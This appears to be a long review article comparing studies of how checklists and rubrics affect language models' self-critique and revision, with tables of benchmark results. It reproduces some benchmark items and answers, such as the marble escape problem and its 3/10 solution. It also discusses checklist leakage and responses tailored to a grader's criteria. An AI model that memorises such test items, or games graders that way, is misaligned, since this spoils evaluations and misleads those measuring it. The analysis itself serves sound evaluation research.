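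GPT-5 ended at only 79.0% with its failed items listed, although its first answers passed nearly as often as Gemini's. Those first answers met just 53.4% of items, against Gemini's 72.5%, so the ones that failed must have missed many more items. This may be because the limit of 10,000 tokens (word fragments) on each response cut off some of GPT-5's answers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a higher limit might change their results.

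### Standard, detection and repair

The gap between no help and the full checklist roughly measures what the model gains from seeing the standard, and the gap between the full checklist and the failed items measures what it gains when someone else finds the faults. Problems the model still fails when given the failed items are, roughly, failures to repair known faults. The table below gives the results in percentage points, after one revision and after four.

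| | Gemini, turn 2 | Gemini, turn 5 | Llama, turn 2 | Llama, turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed without help | 30.7 | 31.3 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Added by showing the checklist | 40.0 | 44.5 | 40.2 | 43.6 |
| Added by marking the failed items | 5.7 | 18.9 | −1.8 | 21.5 |
| Still failing | 23.6 | 5.3 | 56.8 | 30.3 |

By turn five, showing the checklist had helped both models more than twice as much as marking the failures. The models differed mainly in how well they fixed their answers. After four rounds of feedback from the judge on exactly what was missing, Llama still failed 30.3% of problems and Gemini only 5.3%.

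The gains in the second row vary a lot between turns. After a single revision, the judge's marks added only 5.7 points for Gemini and nothing for Llama, which did slightly better with the whole list. Most of the benefit came later. Between turns two and five, Gemini gained 18.3 points with repeated lists of failed items and 5.1 with the checklist. The judge gave new verdicts after every round, and the guided prompt did not tell the model it could stop, whereas a model with only the checklist could decide that it had finished. Gemini's 18.9-point advantage from the judge's marks therefore reflects continued revision as well as knowing which items had failed.

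The revision formula from the first section gives a rough detection rate for turn two if we assume that revision makes no passing answers fail, and that a model repairs the faults it finds itself as often as the ones the judge marks. Gemini repaired 66.5% of its failing answers when the judge marked the faults and 58.4% when it had only the checklist. Under these assumptions, Gemini would have detected about 88% of its failing answers with the checklist (58.4 ÷ 66.5), compared with less than 3% without help.

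Llama repaired 40.4% of its failing answers with the marks and 42.3% without them. The same calculation would therefore imply a detection rate above 100%, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. The full checklist may have helped Llama with the repair itself, for example by listing requirements that the draft already met and that a rewrite should preserve. When shown only its failures, Llama seems to have fixed some items while breaking others. Between turns two and three of guided refinement, its pass rate rose from 43.2% to 59.2%, but the share of items it met fell from 83.4% to 81.7%.

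Gemini's remaining gap at turn five may come from misapplying criteria. *RubricBench* (2026) found that model judges levelled off at about 85% accuracy even with human-written rubrics, partly because they misapplied the criteria.

### Half a checklist

In another condition, Lee and colleagues told models about only half of the checklist items and left them to work out the rest. The models fixed most of what the feedback mentioned and little else.

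This result helps rule out the explanation that the models improved simply because they attempted the problem again. If that were the cause, the unlisted items should have improved along with the listed ones. The comparison is unusually well controlled because the listed and unlisted items belong to the same problem and the same revision. Supplying an item's text therefore affects whether the model meets it.

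But the result is less encouraging for the idea that criteria make a model a better critic. The models worked on the five faults named in the feedback, rather than learning from them what the examiner was looking for and noticing some of the other five. In practice, a checklist can be expected to improve what it mentions, but can't be relied on for much else.

### Where models improved without help

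The averages hide some differences between domains. On the 142 law problems, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points without the checklist (about 11 more passes) and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0 (about 7 more). Both models gained little in mathematics and statistics, while GPT-5 improved there but not in law. The numbers are small, but they don't fit a simple rule that models need written criteria for essays but not for mathematics.

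Bar exam essays may be a special case. Their marking is conventional and model answers are widely available, so a language model may already have learned roughly what examiners look for, even if the prompt doesn't include the criteria.

The scoring method can matter a lot. Without help, Claude Sonnet 4 gained about 13 points (roughly four questions) on the 2024 AIME, a 30-question school mathematics competition, but only 0.8 points on *RefineBench*. Only the final answer counts on the AIME, while a *RefineBench* answer must also satisfy every checklist item about the working. A model can reread a correct solution many times and still not guess which steps the checklist requires it to show.

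Lee and colleagues did not break down the full-checklist results by domain or by whether a problem has a single correct answer, so how much the checklist helped on each kind of problem is unknown. But the gain of more than 40 points could hardly have come from essays alone, because mathematics and statistics make up nearly half of the benchmark.

### What the items give away

Some of the gain from the checklist may be due to leakage. Here are some shortened checklist items from the examples in Lee and colleagues' paper.

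| Problem | What the item requires | What the model learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the running time of a program | Identify the 366-character limit | Nothing, since the question states the limit |
| The same | Suggest a small integer type for storing a variable | A demand it could not have guessed, since the question asks only for a time |
| The same | Examine only the second character of each statement | The trick that makes the program fast |
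| Judge six statements about random variables | Give a valid justification for each verdict | Little beyond the ordinary standard for a proof |
| Find a marble's chance of escape | Recognise that the chance is linear or constant on certain intervals | The hardest step of the solution |
| Name a buyer's remedies for a broken land contract | Discuss restraining orders, reformation and specific performance | Much of the answer |
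| Pick the three correct entries from a list of eight | List only the correct ones, "i.e., 1, 4, and 8" | The answer |

The marble problem shows how much a single checklist item can help. A marble starts at bin 0 in an endless row of bins. From any bin, it jumps *i* bins left with probability (1/3)^*i*, and *i* bins right with the same probability. It escapes if it lands in bin 2025 and melts if it lands in bin 2024. The solver has to find the probability that it escapes, given that it either escapes or melts.

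This looks difficult because there are infinitely many starting bins, each with its own unknown chance of escape. The reference solution proves that the chance is the same, say *a*, from every bin up to 2023, and the same, say *b*, from every bin from 2026 on. Only two unknowns then remain. From bin 2023, the marble moves left with probability 1/2, reaches the exit with probability 1/9 and jumps past both special bins with probability 1/18. The same reasoning from bin 2026 gives a second equation:

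*a* = *a*/2 + 1/9 + *b*/18

*b* = *b*/2 + 1/3 + *a*/18

The solution is *a* = 3/10 and *b* = 7/10, so the marble escapes with probability 3/10. A good school pupil could solve these equations. The checklist contains the insight that leads to them and, in another item, the two ranges of bins.

Lee and colleagues print ten complete examples. One checklist states the final answer, and six others reveal a step or conclusion that the solver is supposed to find. The remaining three, from statistics, engineering and chess, mostly restate the question or require ordinary good practice. Ten examples are too few to estimate how common leakage is in the whole benchmark, but it is likely because the models that wrote the checklists were instructed to look for specific content in the reference answer.

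The marking scheme also encourages checklist items that reveal the answer. The judge, GPT-4.1, received the problem, the response and the checklist, but not the reference answer. An item such as "Does the response reach the correct conclusion?" would have forced the judge to solve the problem itself. Stating the conclusion in the item makes the judge more reliable, but makes the item a poor test of self-critique once the model being tested can read it.

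*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) suggests that this kind of leakage can account for most of a rubric's apparent value. The study compared rubrics from two systems on MedHallu, a test in which a judge must tell correct medical answers from invented ones. One system, RubricHub, could read background text from the same research abstract as the correct answer. It wrote 28.8 criteria per question, many of them stating particular facts, while the other, OpenRubrics, wrote 8.4. The researchers concluded that highly specific rubrics helped mainly because the background text leaked what the judge needed to know. The experiment tested judging, not revision, but the mechanism would be the same.

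A rubric can be more useful than the reference answer. *PaperGym* (2026) uses a teacher model with private information to train a student to write research plans. Students did better when the teacher had the rubric than when it had the reference answer, scoring 14.16 against 13.08 on one measure and 10.45 against 9.57 on another. Perhaps the rubric only directed the teacher to what mattered. Either way, withholding the reference answer does not guarantee that a critic is working without help.

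The same paper describes a method that could settle this issue. The researchers asked a language model which rubric items a reader could infer from the question alone. They call such items leaks, because they want rubrics that test more than the question gives away. In a test of self-critique, though, these items are useful because they add no information that the model couldn't infer from the question. Someone could rerun the full-checklist condition with only those items. If most of the 40-point gain remained, the case that it comes from better criticism would be much stronger.

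### Marking with the list that guided the revision

GPT-4.1 marked Gemini's and Llama's responses using the same checklist the two models had been given. Much of the gain could therefore come from the models tailoring their responses to the marking criteria. Lee and colleagues evidently saw a mild version of this risk, because their prompt tells the model not to format its response as answers to the individual checklist questions.

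A response that passes every checklist item may still have the wrong answer. In one physics problem, the task is to calculate how long a telescope must observe a star to measure its brightness to a given accuracy. The answer is 108 seconds. The ten checklist items follow the method in order, from the star's flux to the exposure time, and the last requires the response to round its result and state it clearly, but none gives the figure of 108. A response that followed every step but made an arithmetic error might pass if the judge did not redo the calculation. Conversely, a correct running time for the program in the table above could fail because the response didn't mention an integer type. For that problem, some of the checklist's benefit comes from revealing the examiner's preferences, which raises the score but hardly improves the answer.

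A fairer test, which used a separate evaluator, found much smaller gains. In *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model scores each draft on explicit criteria and identifies its weakest point, which the writer model then repairs. The method keeps the revision only if it scores higher than the draft by a set margin. A separate evaluator, whose judgments the method never uses, then compares the final response with an ordinary one from the same writer. Across six open-ended benchmarks, this evaluator preferred the method's responses in 59.0% of comparisons when the writer was Qwen3-8B and 57.2% when it was Qwen3.8-27B, where 50% would mean no difference. On three tests with verifiable answers, the average score rose from 36.1% to 38.5%.

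These figures aren't directly comparable with pass rates on a checklist, and the method differs in other important ways. Its criteria describe general qualities and do not come from reference answers, so they should give away less of the answer. It makes only one revision, and it carries over lessons from earlier tasks, although Xu and colleagues attribute most of the gain to repairing the current response. Still, a modest improvement under independent marking is probably a better guide to what explicit criteria do for an ordinary user than a jump from 31% to 76%.

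Xu and colleagues also test the critic before they rely on it. They damage one property of a response, for instance by removing required content or adding an unsupported claim, and check whether the critic prefers the original. They then compare critics on the kind of damage each handles worst and choose the one that does best, because a critic with a good average can still miss one kind of damage. *RefineBench* has no equivalent test for its full-checklist condition. It never asks the model which items its draft fails, so readers have to infer the detection rate from the final scores.

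Another way to separate guidance from marking is to hide the rubric items from the agent. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) outlines a design that turns the pattern of met and unmet items into advice about the research process. For example, an agent might learn that it should look for more evidence, but not which fact the rubric requires.

### The comparisons that are missing

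The condition without help is a weak baseline. Its prompt only asks the model to continue if there is room for improvement, not to criticise its answer, check its steps or reread the question. Models seem to have done little of this on their own. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became 69.7% shorter after the first answer, and in one example from the third turn it declared its solution complete and correct. Its changes often made the answer worse. The second revision repaired 8.1% of all checklist items and spoiled 19.1%.

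The checklist may therefore have helped partly by giving the models something to do. Lee and colleagues didn't test a prompt that asked the models to list the question's requirements and check each one, without supplying any items. That test would show how much of the gain depends on the content of the list. They also don't report how many passing answers the models spoiled with the checklist, but Llama must have spoiled at least a few, because its pass rate fell from 49.5% to 48.2% between turns three and five.

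Only two models revised with the full checklist, and the version of *RefineBench* published at ICLR 2026 adds no others. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026. Newer models would presumably pass more problems at the first attempt, and the SAT results in the previous section suggest that they may also detect more of their own errors. Both changes would leave less for a checklist to add. However, the two models tested differ greatly in ability, and the checklist added almost the same number of points for each.

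The most important omission is a condition with the checklist in the first prompt. Both models saw the requirements only after writing their drafts, a design that Kamoi and colleagues criticise. A model that has a rubric from the start tends to use it as a plan. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), 70 to 73% of the models' private reasoning on medical questions referred explicitly to the rubric they had received, and the models often went through it item by item. If Gemini had used the checklist this way while writing its first answer, it might have passed as many problems without criticising anything.

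## Criteria in the first prompt compared with criteria in the critique

A list of requirements may make a model a better critic, or the model may simply learn from the list what the user wanted. An experimenter can test which is true by giving the model the same list before it writes anything.

### Asking for every word at the start

Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt for one of the seven Self-Refine tasks, in which the model writes text using 20 to 30 given words. The original first prompt contained ten worked examples, each a list of words followed by a sentence, and then a new list, but no instruction to use every word. That requirement appeared only in the feedback prompt, as a question about which words were missing from the draft. The replacement first prompt contained the list of words and an instruction to write a reasonable paragraph that includes all of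 them. The table shows the percentage of required words that the text included.

| First prompt | First draft (1 call) | After self-correction (7 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as Madaan and colleagues reported | 44.0 | 67.0 |
| Original, rerun by Huang and colleagues with GPT-3.5 | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| Rewritten to ask for every word | 81.8 | 75.1 |

In the rerun, one call with the new prompt produced coverage 20.7 points higher than seven calls with the old one. Applying the old critique to the better drafts lowered coverage by 6.7 points.

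The new prompt also asks for a paragraph, while the old examples were single sentences. In the paper's example with 30 required words, the old prompt produced one sentence containing 16 of them, and the new prompt produced a long paragraph containing 29. Some of the improvement probably came from the extra room. The change of format may also explain why the critique did harm, since its prompts came from an experiment with single sentences and may have led the model to shorten the paragraph. The long paragraph lacked only the word "rest", which a simple text search would have shown, so a better critique might have helped even though this one didn't.

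Huang and colleagues explain the result in general terms: if a model is well trained and its first prompt is good, its first response should already be about the best it can give, and any further prompt may make it worse. One objection is that a model writes from beginning to end and can't inspect the finished text while writing. Noticing that a complete draft is 30 words too long is easier than writing to the right length on the first attempt, so a second look could help even a model that knew the requirement from the start.

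### A rubric in the first prompt

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* shows how much a model can gain from criteria without revising a draft. Four small Qwen models answered medical and scientific questions, once from the question alone and once with that question's rubric added. The prompt introduced the rubric as hidden evaluation criteria and told the model to satisfy them without mentioning them. GPT-5.4-mini marked the answers to 4,000 questions in each domain. The scores are weighted percentages of the criteria met.

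| Model | Medicine, without → with rubric | Science, without → with rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 27.0 → 71.0 | 31.0 → 62.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.0 → 78.0 | 38.0 → 73.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 43.6 → 89.8 | 47.1 → 82.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 48.4 → 91.6 | 51.5 → 83.6 |

The two Qwen3 models reason privately before they answer, so they could have drafted and checked a response during that reasoning. But the Qwen-2.5 models, which do not reason privately first, gained about as much. Hidden self-critique is therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

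These gains are about as large as the 40 points that the checklist added in *RefineBench*. The two measures differ, but a gain of that size doesn't require a critique.

The rubrics also contain answers. One question asks which disease a long-term lack of vitamin B1 causes, and the highest-weighted criterion gives the answer, beriberi. Another criterion for that question requires at least four symptoms for each form of the disease, in separate bullet points, which no one could guess from the question. A chemistry rubric includes the reason a certain bond lowers a melting point and requires the term "chelate ring". The table therefore measures the combined value of knowing what the examiner wants and being told part of the answer.

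### A second look at known requirements

Instruction following is a good place to look for a separate effect of critique, because the user's request already contains the requirements. In *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM*, Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) tested DeCRIM ("decompose, critique and refine") on 302 real chatbot requests containing 1,055 constraints. One user, for example, wanted a funny and mean Twitter post with no hashtags. The researchers also used IFEval, a set of 541 requests with artificial constraints that a program can check.

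Mistral 7B, a small open model, first answered each request with a reminder in the prompt to follow all the constraints. The method then split the request into a list of constraints, judged the response against each one separately and had Mistral rewrite it if it failed any, for up to ten rounds. The researchers varied the source of the list and the judge. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the response met every constraint.

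| Critic | List of constraints | Real requests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 76.8 | 60.1 |
| Mistral, giving general feedback | None | 77.2 | 59.5 |
| Mistral | Written by Mistral | 75.2 | 60.1 |
| Mistral | Verified by humans | 78.5 | 62.3 |
| Mistral, trained as a critic | Written by Mistral | 80.5 | 60.8 |
| Mistral, trained as a critic | Verified by humans | 82.4 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4 | Verified by humans | not tested | 68.2 |
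| The benchmark's own marker | Verified by humans | 93.7 | 80.4 |

When Mistral performed every step itself, it gained nothing on IFEval and satisfied five fewer of the 302 real requests. A verified list of criteria helped a little, and a better critic helped much more. The trained critic had learned from GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts and reasoning, so its gains are not intrinsic self-correction. The last row is an upper limit, because its critic is the same model or program that scores the responses. The smaller gains are also somewhat overstated, because Ferraz and colleagues report whichever round scored best.

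Mistral failed as its own critic because it could rarely tell which constraints it had broken. In a separate test of 982 constraints, it scored 21.9% on a measure that combines how many breaches a critic catches with how many of the breaches it reports are real. A critic that rejected everything would have scored 31.4%. The trained critic scored 39.5% and GPT-4-Turbo 65.5%, close to the 66.9% of the weaker of two human annotators. Mistral was given both the request and the individual constraint, so a lack of criteria can't explain its poor score.

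Ferraz and colleagues also tested whether revision was necessary. Mistral discarded each rejected response and wrote a new one, with no feedback except that the last had failed. With the benchmark's marker as critic, new drafts did about as well as revisions, scoring 92.8% on real requests and 81.7% on IFEval, compared with 93.7% and 80.4% for revisions. A reliable critic therefore helped mainly by accepting or rejecting responses, and naming the broken constraints added almost nothing. With Mistral as critic and a verified list, revision did slightly better than redrafting, by 2.0 points on real requests and 2.8 on IFEval. Repeated attempts alone do not explain this part of the gain, which amounts to six responses on the real requests.

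Meeting more constraints can also make a response worse. A separate model compared the general quality of the revised and original responses. On IFEval, it preferred the original more often than the revision for every critic that went through the constraints. With GPT-4 as the critic, the original won 34.6% of comparisons and lost 13.8%. On real requests, revisions usually won or tied.

### Later work on instruction following

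Park (2025), in *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM*, tries to prevent this loss of quality. The method checks first for repetition and broken structure, then for each constraint separately, and revises only the parts that fail. Park found that rewriting the whole response often broke constraints that the draft had met. A stronger model extracts the constraints from the request. A program counts characters for length limits, because models count long texts badly. A judge preferred the revised responses to the first ones in 64.24% of comparisons. However, by the method's own evaluation, only 11,686 of 30,000 responses scored higher after revision.

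Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, come closest to a comparison at equal compute. They attached up to ten instructions, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas, to each of 538 questions, and a program checked the answers. Llama-3.3-70B followed 66% of the instructions when given ten at once. The most successful method raised this to 70% by having the model rewrite its draft five times with the full list in view, then choose the version that seemed to follow the most instructions. A perfect judge choosing among the rewrites would have reached 75%, but Llama judged correctly only 73% of the time.

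Elder and colleagues then had the model write five new answers from the original prompt and choose among them in the same way. This used slightly less compute than rewriting but improved the rate by less. Both versions used the same instructions and the same judge, so the difference suggests that working from a draft is better than starting again. It doesn't show that the model benefited from criticism, because the rewriting prompt told it only that the draft might break some instructions, not which ones. Another method, which used less compute, did identify the broken instructions, but it improved the rate by less. Explaining each breach made that method slightly worse. Stechly and colleagues had similarly found that detailed explanations often added little to a bare verdict.

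The benefit of a second pass also depends on the model and the task. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) gave 14 models the requirements in the original request, then had them reconsider their reasoning and answer and either keep the answer or revise it. Eleven improved on IFEval, but ten got worse on ComplexBench, where the instructions are harder and build on one another. Very small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, got noticeably worse even on IFEval.

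Some studies tell the model that it failed, so it does not have to detect the failure itself. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested whether models follow instructions about how to reason, and told models that had not followed them to try again. Compliance rose but stayed below 45% for every model. The answers also became more accurate, although the feedback did not mention accuracy, which suggests that a second attempt can help by itself. *OctoBench* (2026) took coding tasks that an agent had partly failed and added the failed checks to the user's request as explicit constraints. ChatGLM-4.6 gained 16.79 points from a starting rate of 21.37%, and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 7.20 points. Even exact reports of every violation do not guarantee success. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), average success after up to eight revisions ranged from 17.4% for the weakest of 19 models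 to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The four-cell experiment

A single experiment could separate the effect of knowing the requirements from the effect of checking them. The experimenter would include or omit the criteria in the first prompt, and do the same in the critique prompt, giving four conditions. For each version of the first prompt, both critique prompts should be given the same drafts.

Suppose that a model with no criteria at all scores 40. The invented scores below show what three explanations would predict.

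| Explanation | No criteria | In critique only | In first prompt only | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria only tell the model what the user wants | 40 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Criteria also help it find faults | 40 | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| The model misapplies criteria when it criticises | 40 | 60 | 70 | 65 |

All three explanations predict a gain when the critique supplies criteria that the first prompt lacked, so a gain there doesn't favor any of them. Comparing the last two columns is more informative, because the first prompt states the requirements in both and only the critique prompt differs. Leakage would produce the same pattern as the first row, because a model can use a revealed answer equally well before or after drafting.

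Each version should also use the same amount of computing, and a control group should use the critique's share to write new drafts. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, three copies of ChatGPT debated their answers to school mathematics problems. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time, and two rounds of debate, which took nine responses, raised this to 83.0%. But a majority vote among nine independent answers was right 88.2% of the time. Essays don't allow a majority vote, so a judge must pick the best draft in the control group, and the same judge should pick among the revisions.

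When the first prompt contains the criteria, they are still in the model's context when it critiques its draft in the same conversation. To withhold them, the experimenter would have to start a new conversation that contains only the question and the draft. This doesn't work for a request such as "write a post with no hashtags", because the constraint is part of the question. Studies of instruction following can therefore only compare a general critique prompt with one that repeats the constraints.

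The next table arranges the main results according to this design and adds columns for drafts that received no critique. Each row uses its own measure, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Study | No criteria, no critique | No criteria, general critique | Criteria in critique only | Criteria in first prompt, no critique | Criteria in first prompt, general critique | Criteria in both |
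|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, required words | 53.0 | – | 61.1 | 81.8 | – | 75.1 |
| *RefineBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | – | – | – |
| *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Qwen-2.5-7B, medicine | 33.0 | – | – | 78.0 | – | – |
| Ferraz and colleagues, real requests, Mistral as critic | – | – | – | 76.8 | 77.2 | 78.5 |
| Ferraz and colleagues, IFEval, Mistral as critic | – | – | – | 60.1 | 59.5 | 62.3 |
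| Elder and colleagues, ten instructions, Llama-3.3-70B | – | – | – | 66 | – | 70 |

None of these studies fills a whole row. The largest differences, of 29 to 46 points, are between models that were given the criteria, whether before or after the draft, and models that never were. When the first prompt contains the requirements, the remaining differences are between −7 and +4 points.

Only Ferraz and colleagues report results for the two most important columns. Going through a verified list instead of giving general feedback raised Mistral 7B's score by 1.3 points on real requests, or about four responses, and by 2.8 points on IFEval. When Mistral wrote the list itself, its score was 2.0 points lower than with general feedback on real requests and 0.6 points higher on IFEval. For this model, written criteria did very little to improve the critique itself. But Mistral 7B was a weak critic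 even in 2024, and the better critics in the same study gained much more from the same lists.

The SAT results suggest that newer models could gain more from revision, at least where answers are easy to check, because revision helped on SAT problems even though the first prompt already contained every clause. But the instructions for checking appeared only in the critique, so an experimenter would have to put them in the first prompt too before crediting the improvement to a second look at the answer.

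## Criteria the model writes for itself

Ferraz and colleagues found that Mistral revised slightly better with a list of constraints that humans had verified than with one it had written itself. Most users have no verified list, so for them self-critique depends on how good a list the model can write.

If a model can write the missing standard itself, an implicit standard is no barrier to self-critique, and written criteria help by making the standard explicit. If it can't, they help by supplying outside information. Self-written criteria are a good test of this because they draw only on the request and what the model learned in training, so they can't leak an answer the model doesn't have. Most checklists in *RefineBench*, by contrast, came from reference answers.

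### From a request to a checklist

Suppose a user asks for a two-hour walking tour of an old town for elderly visitors, in under 150 words. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) includes a prompt that has the model turn such a request into criteria before answering. The model first identifies the task and its stated constraints, then sketches what a strong answer would cover and how answers are likely to fail, and finally writes four to seven questions that can each be checked separately.

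The model then judges its draft against each question. For example, a 140-word draft might fill two hours, end with a climb up a bell tower and include no rests.

| Question | Where it comes from | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text under 150 words? | The request | Pass |
| Does the tour take two hours? | The request | Pass |
| Does the route avoid steep climbs? | Inferred from "elderly" | Fail |
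| Are there places to sit down? | Inferred from "elderly" | Fail |
| Does the tour include a restaurant? | The model's own idea | Fail |

In the revision, the model replaces the tower with a garden that has benches and adds a restaurant that nobody asked for. Only the inferred questions supply a missing standard. But a model that didn't account for stairs when it planned the tour may also leave them out of its list of questions, in which case the tower would stay in the plan.

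### TICK and STICK

Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced this approach in *Ticking All the Boxes* (2024). In their method TICK, a model writes a checklist of questions for the request, and a model judge answers each one. In STICK, the self-refinement variant, the model uses its own checklist to revise its response over several rounds. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) credits Cook and colleagues with showing that such checklists bring model judgements closer to human ones.

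*ProgCo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares revision based on a self-written checklist with free-form critique in the style of Self-Refine and with the paper's own method, in which the model writes a small verification program and works through it itself. The table shows percentage scores before revision and after up to three rounds.

| Model and test | First answer | Checklist | Free-form critique | Self-written program |
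|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 73.8 | 75.1 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
| GPT-3.5, IFEval | 58.2 | 59.5 | 59.7 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4o, IFEval | 83.0 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 85.8 | 84.9 | 85.0 | 87.4 |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 76.5 | 77.8 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4o, school mathematics | 95.1 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harder mathematics | 46.8 | 47.4 | 43.4 | 50.6 |
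| GPT-3.5, harder mathematics | 36.2 | 35.8 | 38.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-4o, harder mathematics | 77.2 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 80.0 |

On IFEval, the checklist added 1.8 points on average and free-form critique added 2.0, so writing the criteria down gave no advantage. In mathematics, the checklist changed scores by between −0.9 and +1.3 points.

The programs did better, perhaps because they contain a way to carry out the check. In one problem, a book costs $19.50 after a 25% discount, and the model has to find the original price. The program takes the proposed price, subtracts 25% and compares the result with $19.50. If the model had wrongly added 25% to the sale price, it would have proposed $24.38, and the check would have returned about $18.28 instead of $19.50. The model wrote this criterion without help, and it is easy to apply because it works backwards from the answer.

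However, much of the gain in mathematics came from a step after a failed check, in which the model drafted a new answer, compared it with the old one and used the differences to solve the problem again. Without the comparison and the final attempt, GPT-3.5 scored only 79.1% on school mathematics. A majority vote among ten independent answers scored 84.5% there and 44.2% on the harder set, about the same as the full method.

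### A rubric before the answer

A model can also write its criteria before it drafts anything. Yu, Xu and colleagues (*Think-with-Rubrics*, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write a rubric and then an answer that follows it, with no critique or revision afterwards. They compared this with answering directly and with reasoning freely before answering. They trained each version first to imitate examples from a stronger model, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers for meeting a rubric supplied with the training data. The scores are averages over three tests of instruction following.

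| What the model writes before its answer | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.2 | 53.9 |
| Free reasoning | 52.0 | 54.0 |
| Its own rubric | 53.2 | 56.8 |

With the same reward, writing a rubric therefore had a 2.8-point advantage over free reasoning. The 3.9-point advantage that Yu and colleagues report comes from a version with an additional reward for satisfying the self-written rubric. The advantage also varied across the three tests. On IFBench, the hardest, free reasoning scored 24.8% before reinforcement learning, higher than the rubric version's 23.1% after it.

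In another version, the reward depended on how well the model satisfied its own rubric and whether it kept the list close to ten items, not on the supplied rubrics. The model scored 57.2, slightly more than with the supplied rubrics. The score is not strong evidence that a model can provide its own standard, because training improved the model's answers but made its rubrics worse. When a separate judge used the trained model's rubrics to choose between responses, it was right 68.1% of the time, compared with 71.3% using the untrained model's rubrics.

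Yu and colleagues conclude that these rubrics help the model control its own writing but are of little use as general standards. Their consistency scores fit this conclusion. After imitation training, the model's answers scored only about 60% against the rubrics it had just written. Rewarding agreement with its own rubric raised this to 69% on IFEval and 75% on IFBench. Some of that rise could come from easier criteria, since the rule about length doesn't stop the model from writing items that are easy to satisfy. The method also still relied on outside information, because the model had learned to write rubrics from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

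### Human-written and model-written criteria compared

Judging tasks give the clearest measurement of what models leave out of their criteria, because an experimenter can change who writes the criteria and keep everything else fixed. *RubricBench* contains 1,147 requests, each with two responses and a human verdict on which is better. Annotators wrote a rubric for each request without seeing the responses. The table shows how often seven judges agreed with the human verdict.

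| Judge | No rubric (%) | Its own rubric (%) | Human rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

For six of the seven judges, a self-written rubric added between 1.6 and 6.5 points. Replacing it with a human one added another 22 to 28 points, and this gap was nearly as large for the stronger judges as for the weaker ones. Generating more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four samples and 46.8% with 32. Asking the models to refine their rubrics changed accuracy by about a point at most.

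TICK's checklists recovered only 26% of the human criteria, and 74% of their items matched no human criterion. One request in the benchmark, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", gives no interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to ask for it. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, so a response that invents a rate of 3% scores higher than one that asks. In self-critique, a model that overlooks the missing rate in its draft could also overlook it when writing the checklist, and the draft would then pass.

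The gap between self-written and human rubrics was largest on safety requests. Most methods using self-written rubrics agreed with the human verdict on only 25 to 39% of these requests, while human rubrics raised agreement to about 90%. The human rubrics included when to refuse, which the models' own rubrics often omitted.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary requests. The benchmark was built to favour difficult cases, such as pairs where the worse response is longer or better formatted, which is why some judges did worse than chance without a rubric. A human rubric for a science question may also contain part of the solution. Agreement was much higher on InFoBench, a test of instruction following, where Furuhashi and colleagues found that about two thirds of the items GPT-4o wrote (104 of 158) had a human-written counterpart. Many of the requests in that test include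 explicit requirements, such as a length of about 250 words for a recommendation letter, so a model can find the criteria by reading closely.

### When a poor list does harm

A self-written checklist can also make judgement worse. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) had two 8-billion-parameter models write five rubrics for each pair of responses, and had GPT-5 grade them from 1 to 5. They then measured how often a judge built from the same model chose the better response, using 300 pairs that had both a good rubric (4 or 5) and a poor one (1 or 2).

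| Judge | No rubric (%) | Random rubric (%) | Good rubric (%) | Poor rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 50.3 | 48.3 | 58.5 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0 | 62.4 | 74.7 | 49.3 |

Rubrics can therefore help or hurt a lot, even though a random one has almost no effect on average. A poor rubric reduced Qwen3-8B to chance accuracy. Part of this spread comes from how the rubrics were sorted, because GPT-5 graded each one on how well it separated the better response from the worse one. A user who doesn't know which response is better can't sort rubrics this way.

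Kawabata and Sugawara trained one model to write helpful rubrics and another to reject misleading ones. Across four benchmarks, this raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 74.7% to 78.5%, while ordinary self-written rubrics raised it only to 75.6%. The training used labels showing which response was better, so the second model learned from outside information which criteria to trust.

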